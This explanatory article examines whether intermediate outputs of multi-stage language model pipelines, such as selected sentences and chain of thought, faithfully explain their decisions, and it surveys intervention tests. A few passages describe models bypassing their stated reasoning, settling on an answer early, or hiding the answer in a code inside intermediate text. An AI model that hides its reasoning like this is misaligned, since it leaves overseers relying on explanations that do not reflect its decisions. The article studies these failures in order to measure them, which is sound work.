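# Do intermediate steps in multi-stage language model pipelines explain the final decision?

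## Pipelines, explanations and faithfulness

A multi-stage pipeline is a computer system that reaches a result in several steps, with each step using what earlier steps produced. In many current pipelines, most steps are calls to a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. One call might extract the useful passages from a long document, another might check them, and a last one might return a verdict. Anything a step produces before the verdict is an intermediate output, such as a few selected sentences, a label, a completed checklist, a database query or a paragraph of written reasoning.

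Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) gave an early definition of the practice in *AI Chains*, calling it chaining. A builder breaks a complex task into smaller ones, a separate run of the model completes each, and the output of one or more steps goes into the prompt for the next. In their running example, one call lists the problems raised in blunt feedback on a talk, another suggests fixes for each problem, and a last call writes a friendly paragraph. They recommended chaining partly to improve explainability, suggesting that an opaque model should do less at a time and that people should be able to see and edit the intermediate results.

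A single call to a language model may return only an answer, while a pipeline also produces readable intermediate text that looks like the reasons for the answer. Whether that text gives the actual reasons depends on what the last step did with it, which readers can't learn from the text itself.

### A small example

Suppose a housing office uses a pipeline to decide from surveyors' reports whether rented homes have damp problems. One report, invented for this example, is six lines long.

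1. Reason for visit: the tenant complained of damp.
2. The house dates from 1931 and stands at the foot of a slope.
3. The owner repainted the back bedroom in May.
4. A brown stain a metre wide runs along the bedroom's outer wall.
5. The moisture meter gave a high reading at the skirting board.
6. The gutters are clear.

A model call named the selector receives the report and the question and returns lines 3, 4 and 5. A labeller takes those lines one at a time and marks line 3 "not relevant" and lines 4 and 5 "relevant". A decider, which can answer yes or no, then answers yes, and the office's log shows that answer beside the stain and the meter reading. Most people who read the log would conclude that the pipeline answered yes because of them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a real pipeline with this structure and presented its intermediate outputs as explanations in *A Multi-Stage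 Large Language Model Framework for Extracting Suicide-Related Social Determinants*.

Let X be the input (the report), M the intermediate output (the lines that the labeller let through) and Y the decision. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) uses the same letters. The office's question never varies, so it needs no letter. Where a pipeline has several intermediate outputs, M can stand for whichever one is under discussion. The natural reading of the log is a chain, X → M → Y, in which the input ought to affect the decision through M, the mediator.

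### Bottleneck and bypass

One important fact is missing from the log, namely what the decider received. If it received only lines 4 and 5, the pipeline has a bottleneck, and

Y = g(M),

where g stands for whatever the deciding call does with its prompt. If the decider received the whole report with the two lines repeated underneath, then

Y = g(X, M).

We call this the open design. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast for pipelines that solve mathematics problems. In the strict version, every stage after the first receives only the previous stage's output. In the full version, each stage also receives the original problem. The instructions are worded identically in both versions.

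The difference matters because of line 1. In the open design, the decider's prompt includes the tenant's complaint of damp, which is a decent clue that the house is damp. The decider could answer yes based on the complaint alone. The stain and the meter reading would still be in the log, true and relevant, but they would not have affected the decision. A bypass is a route like this, by which the input reaches the decision without passing through M. In the bottleneck, the complaint cannot reach the decider directly because the selector never passed it on.

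Much of the discussion of bypasses concerns chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) observes that people often treat this text as a window into the model's computation. In the notation above, ordinary chain of thought is an M inside an open design, because the model answers with both the question and M in its prompt. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) points out that nothing in this arrangement prevents the model from bypassing the reasoning entirely. It proposes removing the question before the model answers, which makes the reasoning text a bottleneck. An open design permits a bypass but does not guarantee one, so whether a given model bypasses its reasoning on a given input has to be tested.

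Builders still have a good reason to let the decider see X, because otherwise it loses whatever the selector drops. If line 4 had read "It runs along the bedroom's outer wall", with the word "stain" in the line before, the decider in a bottleneck would have had no way to tell what "it" was. A bottleneck needs M to be enough to decide on without the rest of the input, a condition that Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) call sufficiency in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. They argue that this condition suits tasks where the answer lies in some part of the text, and suits reasoning tasks much less. One of their examples is a question about what people who eat a hamburger with friends are trying to do, with "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" as the options. The written reason, that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time, makes sense as a supplement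 to the question. A model that receives only the reason and the three options, without the question, has a different and rather odd task to solve.

A bottleneck also guarantees less than it seems to. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe pipelines with a bottleneck as "faithful-by-construction (with caveats)", and the caveats are fairly large. The selector has read the whole report, including the complaint in line 1. It could in effect settle on yes because of the complaint, then return the lines most likely to bring the decider to the same answer. The decider would depend on the stain and the reading, consistent with the log, but the complaint would already have determined the answer one step earlier. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examine this possibility for systems that first select words and then predict from them. Such a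 system can meet the usual standard, which is that the selected text was provably the predictor's only input, and still mislead a person who assumes that the selection came before any decision. Viteri and colleagues note that M could also carry the answer in a hidden code, though they expect training to make plain language the easier solution.

### What the model already knows

Another route to Y starts outside the report, in the model's parametric memory. This is the large store of information from training that a language model holds in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The term is prominent in work on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents after receiving a question and a model uses them to answer it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAG. Its design is open,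 because the model that writes the answer receives both the original input and the fetched passages. The paper also lists the ability to inspect the fetched knowledge as an advantage of retrieval.

What a model learned in training can conflict with its prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the example of Argentina's men, who were football's world champions from 2022 until the 2026 final but not after it. A model whose training ended before that final may still give the old answer, even when its prompt includes a newer document.

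To allow for memory, write θ for the parameters. The bottleneck becomes Y = g(M, θ) and the open design Y = g(X, M, θ). Since θ appears in both, withholding the report from the decider does not close this bypass. The decider may have learned in training that the answer is usually yes when an official form asks about damp, and it may answer yes to almost any pair of sentences. The log also has no record of memory's influence to check. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Data Trail* that a model's parameters do not by default link back to the data they came from.

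A trustworthy decider can still use its memory. The connection between brown stains and damp comes only from memory, and without it line 4 would be useless to the decider. A model also should not always follow its prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* mentions false information that an attacker plants in the prompt as a case where people want the model to rely on memory instead. The problem arises when θ determines the answer whatever M contains, because M then explains nothing about the answer.

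### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about natural language processing (NLP), Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that people tend to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Recent work, such as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), still relies on these definitions.

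An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. In the open design of the damp house example, suppose the decider answered yes because of the tenant's complaint, but the log lists the stain and the meter reading as the reasons. This explanation is plausible, since a surveyor would give the same two reasons, but it is unfaithful because they are not why the decider answered yes.

Suppose the labeller in the bottleneck pipeline wrongly passes on only line 3, about the repainted bedroom. The decider answers yes, but would have answered no without that line, perhaps because owners sometimes paint over damp patches. Readers of the log will find this a poor explanation, but it is faithful, at least as an account of the deciding step, and it helps the engineer who has to repair the labeller.

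Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are the most worrying, because an unconvincing explanation would at least put the user on guard. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They write that if the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, this may be the worst case of all.

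They also ask that researchers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so it will depart from what the model did on some input, and a single counterexample shows little. It is more useful to ask for which models, tasks and kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to rely on. A decider might follow M closely when the report is long and muddled, and hardly at all when line 1 reveals the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the available substitutes rest on different assumptions.

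"Faithfulness" has a second meaning that causes confusion, especially around RAG. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) uses "faithfulness to supplied context" to discuss whether a model grounds its answer in the text it received or overrides that text from memory. This is a property of answers, whereas faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense is a property of explanations. The two are related because a document that the model overrode cannot explain the answer. But agreement between an answer and a document is weak evidence for either kind, because the model may already have had the same answer in memory.

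### Three claims in "more interpretable"

Builders call their pipelines more interpretable, transparent or explainable, but they rarely claim that the intermediate outputs are faithful. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas and that researchers often claim it without saying which one they mean. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, report that some researchers still use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably while others distinguish them. They also describe earlier work that lists both chain of thought and retrieval among the ways to explain a single output. A builder who calls a pipeline "more interpretable" could be making any of at least three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

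**The steps can be read.** This is the weakest claim and usually the easiest to establish. The log has to contain what each stage received and returned, in a form that its intended readers can follow. A trial with a few of those readers would settle whether they can. The claim covers only M, not the calls on either side of it. Lipton's strictest sense of transparency requires that a person be able to work through every calculation from input to prediction in reasonable time. Nobody can do that for the selector or the decider, even if the text passed between them is clear.

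**The steps are correct.** This claim can be tested by comparing the steps with a standard from outside the pipeline. Surveyors could go through a few hundred reports and mark the lines that bear on damp. The office could then count how often the selector and the labeller agree with the surveyors, and how many important lines the selector misses. These counts are useful, but they don't show whether the decider used the lines, and treating them as a test of faithfulness can penalize a faithful explanation. Suppose the pipeline wrongly answers yes about a dry house because the decider took fresh paint as a sign of damp. A faithful explanation has to include the line about the paint, but a surveyor would mark that line as irrelevant, so the explanation would lose points for being accurate about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg want human-provided answers kept out of tests of faithfulness because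 such answers reflect what the model should have done.

**The steps produced the decision.** A person who contests a decision by disputing its steps assumes this without noticing. If the landlord proves that the moisture meter was faulty and the stain was old coffee, the answer ought to change. But if the decider relied on the tenant's complaint all along, the landlord has disproved evidence that the decision did not depend on.

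Evidence for the claim has to come from an intervention that changes M, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether Y changes. Agreement between M and Y, such as damp-sounding sentences going with yes and dry-sounding ones with no, is not enough, because both depend on the same report. A damp house tends to produce both a stain for the selector to find and a complaint for the decider to use, so M and Y would agree even if the decider ignored M. Somov and colleagues make this point about models that fill in a checklist and then decide. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) likewise measures a model's accuracy on a document separately from its response to a change in the document's crucial evidence. The test is still necessary when there is a bottleneck, since memory can still determine the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that when designers call a model inherently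 interpretable, this is only a claim until somebody checks it.

Whether M helps people is a separate question from whether it is faithful. In a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights words in its input as the supposed grounds for each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, and they would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlighted words played no part in any of the answers.

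## A clinical pipeline said to explain itself

The damp example copies the structure of a pipeline that Wang and colleagues described in August 2025. Their pipeline reads reports from the National Violent Death Reporting System, a US database. For each suicide, the database holds one report from a coroner or medical examiner and one from law enforcement. People code more than 600 items from these reports by hand, including social factors such as eviction, money problems and trouble at school. The data Wang and colleagues used cover 267,804 suicides between 2003 and 2019.

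Their pipeline automates a small part of this coding. It judges, True or False, whether each of 18 factors occurred in the two weeks before the death. Ten of the factors are rare in the records, so it is hard to train an ordinary classifier to spot them, but a language model can work from a written definition. Wang and colleagues also wanted to avoid "black-box" classifiers, whose reasoning is hard to follow. They consider this a particular problem in suicide research.

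### What each call receives

An ordinary program splits the report into sentences, and then the pipeline makes three kinds of model call. Wang and colleagues call these stages context retrieval, relevance verification and factor extraction. They report using GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old in 2025. The table uses shorter names, with "verifier" for what the damp example called the labeller.

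| Call | What its prompt contains | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | The whole report, and the factor's name and definition | A list of relevant sentences |
| Verifier | One selected sentence, and the factor's name and definition | True or False: is the sentence relevant? |
| Decider | The sentences that passed the verifier, and the factor's name and definition | True or False: do they mention the factor within the two weeks before the death? |

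The decider's prompt does not include the report, so this pipeline has a bottleneck.

The verified sentences may not fully explain the decision, because only the decider's prompt mentions the two-week window. The selector and the verifier look for sentences about the factor, whenever it occurred, and the verifier receives each sentence on its own. Suppose a report contains the sentences "He received an eviction notice on 3 May" and "Officers found him on 9 May" (both invented). The second sentence doesn't mention eviction, so the selector or the verifier could reasonably drop it. The decider would then have to answer True or False with no date to compare with that of the notice. It might answer True on a general expectation that reports mention evictions because they were recent. The log would show the eviction notice as the explanation, although the part of the answer about timing came from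 parametric memory.

### How Wang and colleagues scored explainability

Wang and colleagues define explainability as a model's ability to give "explicit, human-interpretable rationales that justify its predictions". They characterise it by the "quality and correctness of the intermediate outputs", meaning the selected sentences. This definition concerns correctness, but they also say that the sentences "reflect the model's reasoning process", which is a claim about faithfulness that they did not test separately.

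For the scoring, two authors independently marked 655 sentences from 160 reports as relevant or not relevant to a factor, covering 16 of the 18 factors. They discussed their disagreements, and a third author settled any that remained. The two annotators agreed closely (91.8% on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement), so the labels are a decent standard. On average, 59.3% of the selector's results matched the human labels, rising to 73.1% after the verifier.

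Individual factors varied a lot around the average. For substance abuse other than alcohol, verification raised the match from 51.7% to 86.7%. For job problems, the match was 68.4% both before and after verification. For exposure to a disaster, it was still only 54.5% after verification.

Wang and colleagues also tried a much smaller language model, FLAN-T5-base, as the verifier. Without extra training it scored 55.8%, below the selector's own result. After fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), it scored 86.6%. They chose the best fine-tuned version by its results on the same test sentences, so the 86.6% is probably a little too high.

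None of these calculations involves the decision. If a coin toss replaced the decider, the pipeline's explainability score would still be 73.1%, even though the sentences would have no connection with the decisions. The score measures only correctness. Wang and colleagues ran no intervention on the verified sentences and report no results for the decider on unverified ones, so the verifier's 13.8-point improvement may have changed many decisions or hardly any.

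The bottleneck is a better argument for faithfulness than the score. But it also means that a relevant sentence missed by the earlier calls does more harm, and the score gives little information about such misses. The verifier can only remove sentences, so the whole improvement from 59.3% to 73.1% must come from removing irrelevant ones. It may also have removed some relevant ones, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many relevant sentences the selector or the verifier lost.

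By their score, the pipeline is most explainable with the fine-tuned verifier. But in their discussion of limitations, they write that the fine-tuned model is less explainable than GPT-3.5-turbo because it doesn't produce reasoning behind its predictions. As the verifier in this pipeline, GPT-3.5-turbo doesn't produce any either, since it is prompted to answer only True or False. Their remark makes sense only if explainability means more than agreement with human labels, which is how they define it.

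Wang and colleagues published a journal version in *Communications Medicine* on 29 September 2025 and kept the claim. Its plain-language summary goes somewhat further, stating that the pipeline performed better than other advanced language models at extracting the factors and at "explaining its decisions". The experiments in the August version support only the part about extraction. In them, the researchers scored the sentences from the pipeline's own stages and the labels from the small verifiers, but no explanation from a competing system. They could have scored the reasoning of one competitor, DeepSeek-R1, which was instructed to write it out.

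### Accuracy of the decisions

Wang and colleagues tested the decisions themselves on up to 300 positive and 300 negative cases for each factor, comparing the pipeline with four alternatives. The first is BioBERT, an older and smaller language model for biomedical text, which they fine-tuned on about 89,000 cases. The second, an end-to-end baseline, gives GPT-3.5-turbo the whole report and takes its answer directly. The third, a chain-of-thought baseline, also uses a single prompt, but tells the model to find the relevant sentences and then consider the timing. The fourth is the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which they tested on only a subset of 4 to 80 cases per factor because it was expensive to run.

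They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of True answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases the system finds). The scores in the table are averages, across factors, of the scores in their supplement.

| System | 10 rare factors | 8 common factors | Subset, 16 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BioBERT | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, end to end | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
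| GPT-3.5-turbo, chain of thought | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Multi-stage pipeline | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not tested | not tested | 0.73 |

The subset column is not comparable with the other two because its scores are for True answers only. The other columns' scores seem to be averaged over True and False answers, since several are lower than both the precision and the recall beside them.

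On the full test set, the pipeline had the best F-1 score for 9 of the 10 rare factors and 5 of the 8 common ones. It beat the end-to-end prompt by an average of 4.8 points on the rare factors and 7.4 on the common ones. On the subset, the end-to-end prompt beat the pipeline on nine factors, lost on six and tied on one, and it did about as well on average as DeepSeek-R1. Part of this reversal may be noise, because some factors had so few cases, but it makes the advantage of splitting the task look less certain.

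DeepSeek-R1 had the highest precision on 14 of the 16 factors, while the pipeline had better recall than DeepSeek-R1 on 11. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two approaches suit different needs. But the prompts may explain some of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 had to judge whether the factor contributed to the death, whereas the decider only had to judge whether the sentences mentioned it within the two weeks. A stricter question should produce fewer True answers, and so higher precision and lower recall.

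Better answers are a good reason to use a pipeline, but they don't show that its intermediate outputs explain those answers. The comparison with chain of thought comes closest to showing this, because that baseline resembles an open design. The pipeline beat it by 8.8 points on the rare factors and 4.1 on the common ones. The pipeline as a whole changed some answers, but the results don't show whether forcing the decider to rely on the sentences made the difference, because the two systems also differ in other ways. The chain-of-thought prompt specifies an output with room for two short answers and no field for the sentences, so the model may never have written them down. The final question is also worded differently in the two systems.

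### The pilot study

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the selected sentences help people do the coding. Six experts coded 28 reports, seven for each of four factors, without help. At least 24 hours later, they coded the same reports with the pipeline's relevant sentences highlighted.

Accuracy was 81.55% without the highlighting and 83.33% with it. If each expert gave one label per report, that is 137 and 140 correct labels out of 168, a difference of three across six people. The time saving was more noticeable, averaging 62.39 seconds per report. The experts also reported less effort and more satisfaction when they had the highlighting, and they thought it made them quicker and more accurate.

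All the experts worked unaided first. By the second session they had already read every report and practised applying the definitions, and both would make them faster with or without highlighting. A day's gap reduces this effect but is unlikely to remove it, since people tend to remember reports of this kind. No group coded the reports twice without help, so there is no way to tell how much of the 62 seconds came from the highlighting.

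Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They recommend comparing separate groups in future and call their findings "exploratory rather than conclusive". But in the same discussion they write that the study "further validated" the time saving, which is too strong. A well-controlled version would still have tested only helpfulness, because the experts were making their own decisions, not checking the pipeline's.

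The choice of factors makes the small gain in accuracy a little less surprising. For one of the four, exposure to a disaster, barely half of the verified sentences matched the human labels. Another, adverse childhood experience, did not appear in the labelled sentences, so the quality of its highlighting was not measured.

### TrialGPT

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, where they call the explanations from their system, TrialGPT, "faithful". TrialGPT looks for clinical trials that a patient might be able to join. It generates keywords from a note about the patient and uses them to fetch candidate trials. For each of a trial's entry criteria, the model then writes an explanation, lists the relevant sentences in the note, and gives a label such as "included", "not included" or "not enough information".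 Finally, TrialGPT combines the results for all the criteria into a score for the trial.

The model generates the explanation, the sentence list and the label, in that order, in a single call with the patient's note in the prompt. Jin and colleagues describe the model as predicting the label "based on the rationales", but in this open design it can also use the note directly, so the label may not depend on the rationales.

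Three physicians evaluated these outputs for 1,015 patient-criterion pairs. They judged 87.8% of the explanations correct, 9.66% partially correct and 2.56% incorrect. The sentence lists had an F-1 score of 88.6% against the physicians' agreed lists, within the range of the individual physicians (86.9% to 91.5%). The eligibility labels were 87.3% accurate, slightly below the physicians' 88.7% to 90.0%. These are good results for a 2024 system, but they measure only correctness. When Jin and colleagues write that TrialGPT can "faithfully locate relevant sentences", they mean that it finds the sentences physicians would choose. They did not test whether altering an explanation changed the label.

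The ranking step is easier to trace, at least in part. Some of its scores are simple arithmetic on the labels, such as the percentage of applicable inclusion criteria that the patient meets, so anyone can change one label, recalculate the score and see exactly what that label contributed. Other scores come from a further model call, which rates the trial's relevance and the patient's eligibility, and nobody can recompute these by hand. The model's scores also ranked trials better. On a 0-to-1 measure of the quality of the top ten results, the percentage of inclusion criteria met scored 0.61 and the model's eligibility rating scored 0.73. Adding the arithmetic scores to the model's ratings left the result at 0.73. *Recommending Clinical Trials for Online Patient Cases using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which ran TrialGPT on the newer model GPT-4o, used the same mixture of labels and model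 ratings.

Jin and colleagues also ran a small user study, better designed than the one in the suicide project. Two doctors, both among the paper's authors, screened six patients for six trials. For each of the 36 patient-trial pairs, one doctor had TrialGPT's output and the other did not, and each doctor had it for half of the pairs. A reviewer had raised the possibility of comparing the same doctor's times with and without TrialGPT. In their reply in the paper's *Peer Review File* (2024), Jin and colleagues rejected having a doctor repeat the same cases because familiarity from the first session would bias the comparison. The fixed order in Wang and colleagues' study creates the same problem.

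TrialGPT cut screening time by 42.6%. Accuracy was 97.2% with it and 91.7% without it, a difference of two pairings out of 36, which was not statistically significant. The doctors received the system's predictions along with its explanations, so they may have saved some of that time by just reading the predicted answer.

### Decision support with calculated steps

Pehlke and Jansen (2025), in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, are more careful about what they promise, stating that they do not aim to make the language model's internal computations transparent. Their pipeline adds a layer of recorded steps on top of the model, which they call "auditable artifacts". They hope to show which inputs and options the system considered and "why a path was selected". But the recorded steps can show why a path was selected only if they produced the recommendation.

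The pipeline can follow any of three established methods. Two come from game theory, in which a model proposes strategies or moves and assigns payoffs, and a program then works out the equilibria. The third is the Sensitivity Model of Frederic Vester, a method for studying systems whose parts all affect one another. Model calls propose variables from the viewpoints of different stakeholders, merge the duplicates, and rate how strongly each variable affects each of the others, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (strongly). An ordinary program takes over from there. For each variable it computes

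active sum = total of its ratings for affecting other variables,

passive sum = total of the ratings for other variables affecting it.

A variable is "active" if its active sum is above average and its passive sum is not, which makes it a promising place to intervene. It is "reactive" if only its passive sum is above average, "critical" if both sums are, and "buffering" if neither is.

In this step, the intermediate output determines what follows. If fuel prices count as active, that is entirely because of the ratings, and a sceptical reader can change a 3 to a 1 and see whether the role changes. However, model calls produce both the ratings and the final advice. The last call recommends a "single best lever", and its design is again open because it receives the user's original scenario together with the variables, ratings, roles and feedback loops. Pehlke and Jansen require every claim in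 the advice to rest on the calculated results, but this instruction does not guarantee that the model used them.

Pehlke and Jansen compared the pipeline with a human study of clothing shipments from China to the Nordic countries. They ran the Vester method 100 times with GPT-5. On average, the pipeline found counterparts for 55.5% of the 26 factors in the human study, with single runs ranging from 23.1% to 80.8%. The two analyses gave matched factors the same role about 57% of the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to the method, because small changes in the ratings can move a variable from one role to another, and they expect human workshops to vary too. That seems fair, but it also means a second run on the same question could give the user a different set of reasons.

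Pehlke and Jansen also had a GPT-5 model grade each analysis out of 100. The pipeline averaged 92.97, and a reconstruction of the human study scored 93. The grades seem to measure mainly plausibility. The pipeline leaves out the scenario and simulation steps of Vester's method, yet it averaged 11.18 out of 14 points for scenario design. They did not test whether changing the ratings would change the final recommendation.

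## How to test whether an intermediate output affected the decision

None of the clinical and planning pipeline studies described so far included an intervention on an intermediate output. Interventions differ in what the tester alters and holds fixed, so a change in the decision means something different in each case.

Comparing the yes/no answers before and after an edit can miss an effect, because the decider's answer stays the same even if the edit lowers its probability of "yes" from 95% to 55%. When a model's answer probabilities are available, testers usually compare the probability of "yes", written here as p(yes). Some commercial models return only text. For these, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar the new text is to the original answer. A tester can also run each version many times and count the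 answers.

### Removing text

The simplest test removes one piece of text and runs the decider again. Leave-one-out does this for each piece in turn:

effect of piece i = p(yes | all pieces) − p(yes | all pieces except i).

In the damp pipeline, the housing office would delete the line about the stain from the decider's prompt, then put it back and delete the meter reading. Testing each piece takes one extra run.

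Often the question is about a whole set of sentences. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for this, along with seven datasets in which people had marked the text that supports each answer. If x is the input and r is the text that supposedly explains the answer, then

comprehensiveness = p(answer | x) − p(answer | x without r),

sufficiency = p(answer | x) − p(answer | r alone).

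Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should lose confidence when r is removed. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because a low score means the model is about as confident with r alone as with the full input.

Deleting any text can disturb a model, so DeYoung and colleagues also measured the effect of deleting randomly chosen words. On film reviews, deleting the words that an explanation method called LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 for random words. Attention weights, which govern how much a model draws on each word, did much worse on a dataset of medical trial reports. The words with high attention matched the human markings far better than random words did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect), but deleting them had no more effect than deleting random words, and neither had any real effect. Although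 the model was not very accurate on that dataset, these explanations were still clearly plausible without being faithful.

DeYoung and colleagues did not compute sufficiency or comprehensiveness for systems whose second model receives only the selected text, because they considered these systems faithful by construction. Sufficiency would be zero in these systems, since the selected text is already the second model's whole input. Comprehensiveness is still worth measuring, because it can reveal that an answer came from parametric memory or from the wording of the question.

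### Redundant evidence

Removal can fail badly when two pieces of text carry the same information. Suppose that another surveyor's report contains two such sentences (again invented):

- A: "Water has soaked the north wall."
- B: "The north wall is wet through."

The decider gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 when its prompt contains both sentence A and sentence B, 0.85 when it contains only one of them, and 0.10 when it contains neither. Removing both sentences therefore lowers the probability by 0.80, but removing either one alone lowers it by only 0.05. Someone who ran only leave-one-out tests would wrongly conclude that the decider hardly used the sentences.

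The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides that 0.80 between the sentences. It imagines adding the pieces one at a time, records how much each adds when its turn comes, and averages over every possible order. Here there are two orders. A adds 0.75 when it comes first and 0.05 when it comes second, so

Shapley value of A = ½ × (0.85 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.85) = 0.40.

B also gets 0.40. The two values add up to the whole effect, and neither sentence looks useless any more. But the average doesn't show how the sentences interact. The table compares this decider with two others that have the same Shapley values.

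| Sentences in the prompt | Either is enough | Effects add up | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| B only | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fall when A alone goes | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A landlord who disproves sentence A has a strong case against the third decider and almost none against the first. The landlord can't tell from the Shapley value which decider made the decision, so it is better to also report what happens when sentences are removed individually and together.

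A tester can try every combination when there are only a few pieces. Ten pieces need 1,024 runs, but twenty need more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which applies Shapley values to retrieved documents, notes that calculating them exactly is feasible only for a small number of documents. It also notes that documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap, so redundancy is to be expected in RAG.

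Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied repeated facts in real documents such as company reports, where a sentence often repeats a figure from a chart. They gave four models sets of six pages and covered the place that a benchmark listed as the source of the answer, then every place they had found that stated the same fact. Where the pages contained a second copy, 41% to 56% of correct answers, depending on the model, stayed correct when they covered only the listed source but not when they covered all the copies they had found. GPT-6.1 Sol kept 93.8% of its correct answers in the first case and 53.1% in the second. Covering random lines of the same total area changed at most about 10% of answers.

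These percentages come from only 25 to 32 answers per model, and the researchers chose documents that contained copies. In a more representative sample, they still found a copy outside the listed source for about a fifth of the questions, and their human reviewers' corrections suggest the true share is nearer a third.

Removing one passage shows whether the decision depended on that passage, and removing every passage that states the same fact shows whether it depended on the fact. As Yuan and colleagues point out, neither test shows which passage the model used. If passages A and B both state the fact, no pattern of removals can establish that the model got it from A.

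### Many random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, have a cheaper way to deal with long prompts. Their method deletes a random half or so of the sentences, records how likely the model is to give its original response, and repeats this with a new random selection. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

predicted score = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's estimated influence. The score is the logit of the probability, ln(p / (1 − p)), which avoids predictions below 0 or above 1. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it allows the method to work with surprisingly few runs. In one example, 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

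To check the weights, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the highest-scoring sentences and measure how far the probability of the response falls. They also test whether the formula correctly ranks new random deletions by their effects.

They expect the formula to do worse when several sentences contain the same information, and the invented example shows how. When fitted to all four combinations of A and B without LASSO's penalty, the formula gives the two sentences equal weights. It predicts a probability of about 0.21 with neither sentence, 0.70 with either one alone and 0.96 with both. It therefore predicts a fall of 0.25 when only A is removed, five times the true fall. The ranking check would not detect this error, because the predictions are still in the right order. A tester should also compare the predicted probabilities with the real ones.

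With real copies, Yuan and colleagues found that ContextCite divided the score among them. The listed source scored about a third as much as a comparable passage without copies, while all the copies together scored about the full amount. Adding up the scores of passages that state the same fact is a sensible remedy if the tester can find them all.

ContextCite can also miss a source's influence when that influence passes through the model's earlier output. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." To find what led to the second sentence, ContextCite deletes text from the source but keeps the first sentence in place. The model can still work out the age from the first sentence, so the source seems irrelevant. Similarly, once a pipeline's selector has copied a fact out of a report, deleting the fact from the report makes no difference unless the selector runs again.

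### Substituting a different value

Instead of deleting the meter reading, the office could change "high" to "normal". The effect is

p(yes | original text) − p(yes | altered text).

Substitution keeps the prompt complete and grammatical, and it lets the tester predict which way the decision should move. A decider that uses the reading properly should become less likely to answer yes. Tests of citations often use this method, planting a false fact in a source and checking whether it appears in the answer.

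Redundancy also complicates tests that edit a sentence instead of deleting it. If sentence A now says the north wall is dry while sentence B still says it is wet, the decider has to resolve a contradiction. Its probability of yes might fall to 0.50, a much bigger change than the 0.05 from deleting A, but part of that change reflects how the decider handles conflicting evidence. To test reliance on the fact, the tester has to change both sentences.

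Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, extend substitution from words to concepts, such as a person's age or gender. A helper model lists the concepts in a question, suggests other plausible values for each, and rewrites the question with one concept changed. The researchers then compare two quantities for each concept C:

causal effect of C = average, over the alternative values, of KL(answers to the altered question ‖ answers to the original),

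implied effect of C = average share of explanations, over the original and altered questions, that present C as a reason.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions move apart. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two quantities across concepts. It is high if the explanations mostly mention the concepts that changed the answers.

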